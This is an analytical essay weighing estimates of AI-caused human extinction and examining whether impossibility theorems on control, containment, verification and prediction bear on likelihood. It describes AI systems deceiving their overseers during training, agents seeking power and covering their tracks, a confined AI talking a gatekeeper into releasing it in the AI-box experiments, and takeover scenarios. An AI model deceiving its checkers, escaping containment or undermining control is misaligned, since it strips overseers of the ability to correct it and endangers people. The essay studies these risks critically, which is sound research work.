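The model borrows an idea from cryptography. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one character produces a completely different output. Landry and Sandberg ask how closely an AGI's effects on the world resemble this scrambling, and how the action sequences that would kill everyone are distributed among all the sequences it could take. If lethal and harmless sequences are finely mixed, a control system simpler than the AGI may be unable to tell which kind is coming, but it could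 stay well away from the lethal ones if the two kinds lie far apart.

Ellen described the model as work in progress. A sceptic who had read the research proposal expected the work to produce a correct theorem with little relevance to AI, because the premises would be too strong. Even a relevant theorem would show only that AI cannot be contained. The claim that extinction becomes certain over time would still rest on the informal argument about selection.

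### Objections to substrate-needs convergence

A commenter under *The Control Problem* found the ecological perspective valuable but the claim of inevitability unsupported. The commenter agreed that machines' physical needs may reveal more about their long-run tendencies than their current goals do, but argued that machines could get what they need from the rest of the solar system, or live in symbiosis with us, as different organisms have done before.

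Ellen replied that a population of competing parts doesn't make collective decisions. He compared it to an invasive species in Australia, which nobody expects to move to another island as a group. If some of the machinery left for space, other parts would stay. As for symbiosis, he asked what humans could offer machinery that does every job better than we do. This is a good answer if symbiosis means trade, but it doesn't cover machinery that keeps us alive because its designers made it care about us. The argument depends on showing that no such design could last.

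The commenter pressed this point by asking why, if parents can teach an infant to use a toilet, people couldn't teach a civilization of machines to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that infants depend on adults for survival and descend from children who did well by listening to them, whereas self-sufficient machinery wouldn't depend on us. He added that civilization survives the children who refuse to learn, but a few disobedient machines could be enough to end it. The commenter replied that alignment researchers are trying to design into AI what evolution gave to children, and that a superintelligence might guard its values so well that we wouldn't expect a failure even over geological time. On this view, the obstacles could make safe AGI impractical but don't make it logically impossible.

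Another critic asked why failures should accumulate. Semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, but their errors don't build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines detect and correct them. Ellen agreed that factories don't fail this way, but attributed this to their dependence on workers, suppliers and customers. A factory that killed too many people would have to close. Self-sufficient machinery wouldn't face that pressure, so deliberate control would be the only safeguard.

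The critic also mentioned Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has made a similar argument about natural selection among AI systems. Hendrycks thinks people can counter the pressure, for example by designing the systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. If people can ensure that benign systems are the ones that spread, selection works in our favour. The critic added that respected scientists have often been wrong about evolution, and doubted that an argument of this type could justify 99 percent confidence.

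Ellen himself says the central question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. His list of limits makes a plausible case that control will always be incomplete, but it doesn't show how much control human survival requires. Survival requires correcting only enough of the effects that both help the machinery spread and make the Earth less habitable. The human body has a similar problem. Some mutations let a cell escape control and multiply, which is how cancer begins. The body's defences against this are incomplete, but in most people they work for decades. They don't work forever, so the comparison gives some support to each side, but it shows that incomplete control can last a long time.

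### Where the two arguments part

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy argues that humans would lose control, which he says "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that a superintelligence makes all the decisions. He gives the example of a baby, which gets its more intelligent parents to serve its interests. The baby isn't in control, but it is far better off than a baby without parents. If humanity ended up in that position, Yampolskiy would be right about control even though nobody had died. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, he also needs the premise that a superintelligence nobody controls will almost certainly kill everyone.

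Landry and Ellen don't need this premise, because extinction is the conclusion of their argument. They think it would follow even if the designers had made the system care about people. But their argument doesn't give a date. A probability that approaches certainty over unlimited time can still be small after a hundred years, the period Fridman asked about. Even if we accept Landry's limit of 500 years, we don't know how much of the danger falls in this century. Anyone who uses substrate-needs convergence to complete Yampolskiy's argument therefore has to accept its time span too, and can't conclude that extinction is nearly certain in the next hundred years.

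## Other positions: high risk on other grounds, moderate estimates, no number

Most people who think AI could kill everyone don't rely on an impossibility proof, and that includes the best-known pessimists.

### Near-certainty without a theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their thesis, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, applies to any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition that the book's title omits. Better techniques might therefore save us, which Yampolskiy's thesis doesn't allow.

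The usual lists of estimates put Yudkowsky at "above 95 percent". In 2022 he made a stronger but conditional claim, that a powerful AGI built with the techniques available then would kill everyone "with probability roughly 1". *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* summarises his and Soares's view as about a 0 percent chance of survival at present.

Yudkowsky claims that failure is likely, not just that safety can't be guaranteed. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that did some world-changing piece of engineering with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yampolskiy, who rules out partial safety, would reject that system. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a step from "no guarantee" to "almost certain failure", but it does need evidence that failure is likely, and he looks for it in how developers train AI.

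Developers shape a system by letting it act and adjusting it according to the results. They can't do this for lethal actions, because a system that kills its operators leaves nobody to adjust it. They have to train it where it is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to a setting where it could kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects that it won't, because a more intelligent system has options it never had in training, and some problems may appear only once it is dangerous. One such problem is that a system may behave well to deceive the people checking it. For want of better information, he guesses that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, so about half of them would appear only after systems have begun to deceive.

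Yudkowsky thinks the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability is decisive, because a serious failure would leave no chance to try again. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because others will catch up. In his 2022 account, two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world, five more can do it too. He argues that somebody would have to use a powerful AI to stop them, and that an AI powerful enough for that is itself dangerous.

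He doesn't think any of this is impossible in principle. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yampolskiy's view implies that no such textbook could ever be written.

Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy also draw different lessons from perpetual motion. Yudkowsky's *On Doing the Impossible* (2008) distinguishes provable impossibility from his own looser use of the word, and uses perpetual motion as its example of the provable kind. He writes that we understand gears, so we can prove that no collection of them will form a perpetual motion machine. In a field people don't understand, he argues, many problems look impossible, and some stop looking that way after a few years of work. He had himself written off the problem of precisely understanding intelligence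 before he took it on. By this standard, Yampolskiy's comparison works only if we understand superintelligence about as well as we understand gears.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's response is inadequate in too many ways for a project to overcome these difficulties by luck. He places us at the low end of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which early improvements barely raise the chance of success and later ones raise it quickly. An improvement that multiplies the odds of survival by ten would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 1 percent, but a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. His near-zero figure therefore depends on where we are on the curve, which he has to judge from many things, including how careful the AI companies are.

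Critics mostly attack this judgement. A review in Lawfare argues that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third offers the most grounds for optimism. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, calls its level of confidence unjustified and describes one way that period could go well. Developers would train AI agents about as capable as people, under close oversight, until they could trust them with wide powers. They would then have these agents work out how to align much more capable systems.

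The obvious objection is that giving the agents wide powers is already the first critical attempt. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces much of the dispute to how hard it would be to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than humans. A commenter under *The problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, thought that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. That would lower a starting estimate of 95 percent to about 32 percent, which is still a terrible risk but far from a certainty.

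### Estimates between a few percent and 90 percent

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky on many points. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk. Still, his probabilities are far below Yudkowsky's.

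His newest figures date from September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. A constant 4 percent a year would give about 11.5 percent over three years, so he expects the yearly risk to rise.

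He thinks AI systems could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Within six months, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it has since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed nearly a decade ago. Progress that fast would leave little of the three years the commenter was counting on.

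Christiano also worries that by training AI agents to maximize reward, developers could motivate them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

Christiano is close to Yampolskiy on one step. He expects that we will permanently lose control of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment. But he thinks people could still achieve robust alignment, and he wants developers to slow down where necessary, share evidence about the risks and work towards common standards. He is also less definite than Yampolskiy about what follows a loss of control, writing only that most people "could die".

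In 2023 Christiano gave a more detailed set of estimates, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays out:

- He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build later.
- He gave 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9.
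- He gave 46 percent to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within the same ten years.

The usual lists give Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 50 percent, which roughly matches the last of these figures. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gave an estimate of about 10 percent, but only for a narrowly defined failure of alignment.

Christiano asked readers to treat the 2023 numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He thought it was unclear how hard the problem would be. Nobody knew, for example, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He therefore had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the risk was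 real and hard to fix.

Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. He arrives at this estimate partly by deferring to others. In 2024 he distinguished this figure, which takes everything into account, from his independent impression, which was above 50 percent.

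Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". That figure is the top of the range usually attributed to him, and it could include many outcomes besides extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and Royle both repeat it without a deadline or a breakdown by cause. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Amodei's company, Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios, people in AI labs can use a figure like 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

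In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, considered an imaginary company, Magma, with good reason to think that it could develop transformative AI within a year, in a world otherwise much like today's. He went through ways Magma might align its AI and ways this might fail, and couldn't tell how they balanced out. He concluded that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in this situation under 10 percent or over 90 percent. The range describes how much confidence he thought the evidence could support, and it applies to takeover by an AI that arrives soon. Lists of p(doom) estimates often print it as "10–90%", as if it were his own forecast.

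In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky tells a story in which humanity avoids an AI takeover without any highly surprising research insights. He thinks we should assume by default that luck could be enough, and that those who deny this bear the burden of proof. Yampolskiy puts that burden on the optimists, but he dismisses luck only for developers who pick a design blindly. Karnofsky's developers are trying to make their system safe and may find this easier than they feared. Karnofsky also denies that we are at the bottom of Yudkowsky's logistic curve, so he expects every bit of improvement to help.

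Uncertainty doesn't always lead to a middling probability. Someone who has no idea which lottery numbers will come up should still be nearly sure that their ticket will lose. Karnofsky's range is right only if many different courses of events end in survival. Yudkowsky thinks hardly any do, so he could be unsure about almost every detail and still keep his 95 percent estimate.

### Refusing to give a number

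Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the risk of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Hinton also calls such estimates wild guesses in the remark about gut feelings that Axios quotes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed argument for this view. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to companies or academics making them. They largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so to those people, and that a number isn't a justification unless somebody can explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability.

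The most common way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. It has to decide which drivers are similar, but this choice may change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. The choice matters more in politics. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, this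 would probably yield a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology.

A well-supported theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts occur by extrapolating from thousands of smaller ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation AGI would need from guesses about the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't settle whether people would lose control of it. An impossibility theorem is also deductive, but unlike the asteroid model, it doesn't give scientists a way to derive a rate.

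The last possibility is to trust forecasters who have been right before. Someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can hide enormous errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first reports them exactly, while the second never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million. Her estimate for that event is ten thousand times too high, but the error hardly affects her score.

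The second forecaster never gives a probability below a minimum ε, which here is 0.01. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this score, she loses an amount of order ε on each event rarer than ε. Only a share ε of all events is that rare, so her average loss is of order ε². Chance variation in an average over N forecasts is of order 1/√N, so the loss becomes visible only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the average loss is of order ε³ and becomes visible only after around 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion.

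These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, only their disagreements would affect the comparison, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still more than anybody is likely to answer. Without a usable track record, a government has no good way to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as they did even in the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best so far.

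The usual reply is that decisions require some estimate, even if no one states it. Suppose a ban would certainly prevent extinction, and a government considers extinction a thousand times as bad as the ban. The ban is then justified if the chance of extinction without it is above one in a thousand. A government that weighs the two harms this way and refuses the ban is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a rough threshold too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, they commented that this was about a thousand times too high for them to comfortably call techno-optimist. That would put their own limit near 0.015 percent.

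A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended explicit numbers in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. According to the summary posted with it, the numbers let others track who consistently predicts AI progress correctly, and they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, because forecasters can show skill at those, but they don't think this skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

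Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A commenter under their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates first. This is nearly the reverse of Yampolskiy's burden of proof, and neither rule is evidence of how high the risk is.

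Another commenter pointed out that governments need to know what difference a policy would make, which p(doom) doesn't measure. If everyone were certain that we would deflect an approaching asteroid, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but we would still have to deflect it. Asking what would happen if people did nothing is much harder with AI than with asteroids, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to avoid it, against 15 percent overall, but he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning.

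### Where they part from the impossibility theorists

Four questions separate these people from Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen.

1. Does a proof that nobody can guarantee control make failure likely? Yampolskiy's argument needs it to. Yudkowsky reaches near-certainty without such a proof, and Christiano and Karnofsky think that humanity may survive without a guarantee.
2. Does the risk continue year after year until it adds up to near-certainty? Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen think it does. Yudkowsky expects the decisive failure on the first critical attempt. Christiano said in 2023 that almost all of his probability of takeover fell within ten years of building powerful AI.
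3. Does loss of control lead to extinction? Yudkowsky expects no survivors. Christiano's 2023 figures imply that most people die in about half of all takeovers.
4. What could justify confidence above 99 percent? Yampolskiy relies on proof. Karnofsky distrusted anything above 90 percent for the case he considered, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that no current method can justify a specific figure of any size.

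## What the theorems prove, and whether they bear on likelihood

In the control paper, Yampolskiy draws on results from thirteen fields, including control theory, economics and physics. Most of the theorems among them are sound mathematics. They can support a probability of extinction above 99 percent only if they imply that failure is likely, and whether they do depends on what each theorem assumes and proves.

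### Rice's theorem and four different claims

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that is semantic, meaning it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial, meaning some programs have it and others don't. No procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

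*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to AI. It assumes we already have a program that takes an AI's input and output and classifies the AI's behavior as "aligned" or "misaligned". Even then, no procedure can determine for every AI whether its behavior would be classified as aligned on every input. Yampolskiy uses the theorem in the same way and calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", but non-triviality in Rice's sense has no degrees. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is as non-trivial as whether it is safe, and for many programs this is easy to determine.

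A small example helps to show how little follows. Call a program unsafe if it ever sends the command FIRE, and consider three programs:

- Greeter prints "hello" and stops.
- Trigger sends FIRE if the user types 7.
- Searcher goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and sends FIRE if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes.

Greeter is plainly safe and Trigger is plainly unsafe. Searcher is safe if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742, is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but mathematicians have tested every even number up to four billion billion without finding an exception. People who cite Rice's theorem against AI safety can have any of four claims in mind:

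1. *No procedure can check every program.* This is true, by Rice's theorem.
2. *Nobody can check this program.* This is false of Greeter and Trigger. Nobody has managed it for Searcher, but somebody may prove the conjecture next year.
3. *This program is unsafe.* This is true of Trigger and false of Greeter. Searcher is very probably safe, although nobody has verified it.
4. *Most of the programs we would build are unsafe.* This depends on what we build. If a company writes 97 programs like Greeter, two like Searcher and one like Trigger, at most 3 percent of its programs are unsafe. If a competitor writes 97 like Trigger, two like Searcher and one like Greeter, at least 97 percent are.

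Rice's theorem establishes only that no procedure can check every program. It holds for both companies, so we can't use it to determine which of them we resemble. It also doesn't make any single program uncheckable. Searcher is either safe or unsafe, so either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct about Searcher. The difficulty is knowing which one, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that people will fail to find out.

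People have proved that many useful programs do what their specifications require. In 2009 a team in Australia proved this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The team wrote the program with the proof in mind, which is much easier than checking a finished program written by someone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this point about AI in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. If we had to work out how to control a machine that somebody had handed us, Russell writes, "we would be toast", but fortunately we get to design it.

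Yampolskiy agrees in theory but not in practice, and supports this with a rough calculation. More than 10,000 people attend a top machine learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to its safety workshop, so safety-minded researchers have about a 1 percent chance of building the first AGI. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9 percent. He concludes that there is around a 91 percent chance we will have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

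This is one of the few places where he tries to get from a theorem to a likelihood, and the argument fails. "Arbitrary" in Rice's theorem means any program at all, including one designed to defeat the checker. An AI that careless developers train comes from a particular method, so it isn't arbitrary in that sense, and some check may well work on most of what that method produces. Workshop attendance is also a poor guide to who will build AGI. Even taken at face value, the calculation yields a probability of doom above 99 percent only if the careless developers always cause a catastrophe and the careful ones cause one at least eight times in nine.

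### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) divides containment into two tasks: predicting whether a program will harm people, and blocking it if and only if it will. The paper gives a short proof that no procedure can always make this prediction.

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect harm predictor.
2. Take any program and any input, and write a new program that first runs the original one in isolation and then, if the original ever finishes, does something harmful.
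3. The new program harms people exactly if the original one halts.
4. Anybody with the predictor could therefore find out whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The paper applies this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. These assumptions seem reasonable. The paper's definition of containment is much more demanding, because a control strategy has to stop every harmful run and permit every harmless one. By that standard, a guard who admits nobody without a pass has failed, since he turns away honest visitors who left theirs at home. The theorem doesn't rule out a control system that blocks everything it can't show to be harmless. Such a system might block so much that the AI would be useless, but the theorem doesn't determine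 how much usefulness would be lost.

The argument received a lot of press attention when a journal published it in 2021. In the abstract of that version, Alfonseca and colleagues describe "total containment" as impossible in principle, which is a fair summary of what they proved. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

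Alfonseca and colleagues write that nobody can prove opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People still use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. The paper says it is not obvious whether a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense, and that "computability theory cannot answer this question". A p(doom) is an answer to that question, so it has to be based on something other than computability theory.

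They compare the problem to finding busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No general procedure can identify these either. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved, so nobody knew whether any of them beat the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that none did. But the behaviour of at least one machine with only six states depends on an unsolved mathematical problem, and an AI is far larger than that.

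Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the step from Rice's theorem to containment. By his definition, a contained machine must not leak dangerous information in its output or while it is computing. Two programs can give identical outputs even though one briefly writes a secret into memory, where somebody could read it before the program erases it. Containment in this sense isn't purely semantic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and it remains open whether a procedure could check for containment.

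Fox accepts the original result if containment means only harmless output, so he and Alfonseca's team mostly disagree about a definition. He still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper over text chat to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded three times. The experiments have little to do with decidability, but they are a good reason to worry about containment. They are also the right kind of evidence for a forecast because they show how often a particular safeguard failed, although five trials with a human playing the AI can't support a precise figure.

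### Machines that halt

Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same theorem. Nobody can check every AI, but developers could prove that a finite set of components is aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Every AI built this way would be aligned, and there are infinitely many such AIs.

The simplest case is a neural network that performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. Since it always halts, someone could in principle run it on every possible input and show each output to the judge. This is hopeless in practice because, at eight bits per character, there are 2^8000 possible prompts of 1,000 characters, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo's team therefore suggests a filter, in which the judge examines each output as the network produces it and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default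 answer. The system then never gives an output that the judge would reject, and nobody has to check the network.

The construction refutes the claim that no AI could be provably aligned, at least relative to a given judge. But writing the judge may be the hardest part. It would have to detect harm in a superintelligence's plan, whose effects might take years to appear, and many philosophers doubt that any finite set of rules could capture human values. The guarantee also covers only single outputs, whereas an agent runs a network in a loop, and steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. Melo's team would cap the number of steps so that the agent always stops, which makes its alignment decidable again. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), concedes that this makes it possible to ask whether a system is aligned but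 doesn't make it aligned, so the word "resolve" in the later title is too strong.

### The good regulator theorem

Yampolskiy's claim that people can't control what they can't model rests on a theorem from 1970. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. But Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that the theorem applies to optimal control, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

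A household thermostat shows the difference. It turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when the room rises above 21. It has no model of draughts, sunshine or open doors. The temperature is rarely exactly 20 degrees, but the room stays warm enough.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument about regulators that detect disturbances only through the errors they are supposed to prevent. If such a regulator prevented every error, it would lose the information it needs to work, so it is "fundamentally incapable of being 100 percent efficient". All thermostats have this limitation, and they are still useful.

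The thermostat's errors are small and frequent, though, and none of them destroys it. Operators couldn't regulate a superintelligence by its errors if the first error they could learn from also killed them. This objection is serious, but it depends on the assumption that no small, instructive failures would come before a fatal one. The good regulator theorem doesn't establish that assumption, so people who make it need evidence from AI development, which is where Yudkowsky looks for it.

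### The "Disobey!" paradox

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can have explicit control of an AI consists of giving it the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it still hasn't followed the order. He models this on Gödel's incompleteness proof and on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

Yampolskiy's proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. It shows that no agent can obey every order in a language rich enough to express contradictory ones. A butler can't obey the order "Disobey!" any more than a superintelligence can, and a lift avoids the problem only because its buttons can't express that order. If a superintelligence failed only on contradictory orders, its owners would still have all the control they could want.

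The LessWrong reader who objected that Yampolskiy dismisses everything between the two extremes of control also criticized von Wendt and Ellen's summary more broadly, in a comment that got more votes than the post. The reader agreed that controllable superintelligence faces severe problems but completely disagreed that the arguments prove anything about impossibility. The reader wrote that the arguments were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics" and that the claims should be weakened to match their support.

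The criticism seems right about the proof. The summary concludes that "no such design is possible", but the argument shows only that the intermediate designs come without a guarantee. Yampolskiy himself describes an equilibrium in which people trade some of the system's capability for some control. He writes that such a system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of ...". If that is possible, the missing guarantee can't by itself make catastrophe nearly certain.

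### Unpredictability and unverifiability

A chess player can't predict the next move of a much stronger program, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. He can still predict that it will win. Yampolskiy's argument that people can't predict a superintelligence's decisions applies to individual decisions, like the program's moves, and it leaves open how well we could predict the outcome. The predictable outcome may be a bad one, as it is for the chess player, who expects to lose. But whether we would lose depends on what the system is trying to do, and we can't infer that from its decisions being unpredictable.

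Other results in this area have similar limits. Yampolskiy cites a theorem by the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents can't learn to predict one another, which leaves open how common those situations are. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways, where "irreducible" roughly means that the only way to find out what it does is to run it. That would make a powerful AI hard to predict in detail, but we might still be able to predict its behavior in broad terms, just as we can be sure that July in Madrid will be warmer than January without being able to predict the weather in detail.

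A proof used to verify a system is only as reliable as its assumptions. Yampolskiy cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds a limit based on Gödel's theorem. Any formal system rich enough to describe an AGI leaves some true statements about the AGI's alignment without a proof. In such a case, the AGI "is genuinely safe", but a verifier that uses the formal system can't establish it. The paper presents this result as pessimistic, which it is for anyone who hoped to certify every safe AGI.

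Undecidability does not apply to systems with a finite memory, but checking them can take an enormous amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, then lists results on how hard verification is. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verification is harder still for one simplified type of transformer, because the memory a checker needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists the amount of computation required as one of five barriers, along with the difficulty of finding, learning and storing a safe design and the tendency of training to make matters worse.

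These are also worst-case results, so they don't rule out verifying particular networks. In the 2017 paper containing the NP-completeness proof, Guy Katz and colleagues also presented a tool for verifying neural networks and used it to prove safety properties of networks for a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each of those networks had only about 300 of the units that make verification hard, though, and nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model. The difficulty of verification is a good reason to expect that companies will release powerful AI without a proof of safety, but it doesn't show how likely that AI is to be dangerous.

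Brcic and Yampolskiy record whether each result in their survey has been proved. The table gives their verdicts on the results that matter most here.

| Result | Proved? | Qualification in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Yes | Holds within its assumptions |
| Uncontainability | Yes | None |
| Unverifiability | Yes | None |
| Good regulator theorem | Yes | Optimal control only |
| Law of requisite variety | Yes | Perfect information and infinite speed |
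| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Yes, but not rigorously | Doubt about the definition of "superhuman" |
| Uncontrollability of AI | Yes, but not rigorously | "Under degenerate conditions" |
| Uninterruptibility (nobody can reliably stop the AI) | No | Open, with results only under limited assumptions |

The strongest of these theorems are about programs in general. Only the control paper's own result is directly about controlling AI, and one of its two reviewers here is Yampolskiy himself.

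### The worst case and the typical case

The control paper and a longer version, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), cover only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy compares this approach to cryptography and risk management, where the worst case gives a lower bound on the resources needed to fully solve the problem.

This is a reasonable way to study security, but it leaves out what a forecast needs. If *d* stands for a possible design and developers will build one of them, the probability of catastrophe is

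P(catastrophe) = Σ P(they build *d*) × P(catastrophe, given that they build *d*),

where the sum runs over all designs. A worst-case theorem concerns the most troublesome *d*. It provides no information about how likely anybody is to build that design, and without those weights there is no way to calculate the sum.

Cryptography, one of Yampolskiy's own examples, shows how much a problem's worst case can differ from its typical cases. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-complete problem. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later, because the instances the cipher produced were easy to solve. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, which a proof about the worst case doesn't guarantee.

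One group of theorems in the survey, the "no free lunch" theorems, does concern averages. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Machine learning beats guessing in practice because the problems people give it are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. The AI systems that developers build won't be a uniform sample of all possible minds either. They could be safer than average or more dangerous, since developers select for capability as well as good behaviour.

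One unsafe system might be enough to cause extinction, even when most are safe. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that if somebody built an advanced AI and proved it safe, another person could still copy the program, remove its safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could take it back. This danger is real, but the argument shows only that an unsafe version could exist. The risk depends on who can get the program, how hard the safety features are to remove, and how well other systems could defend us.

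### Is safe AI like a perpetual motion machine?

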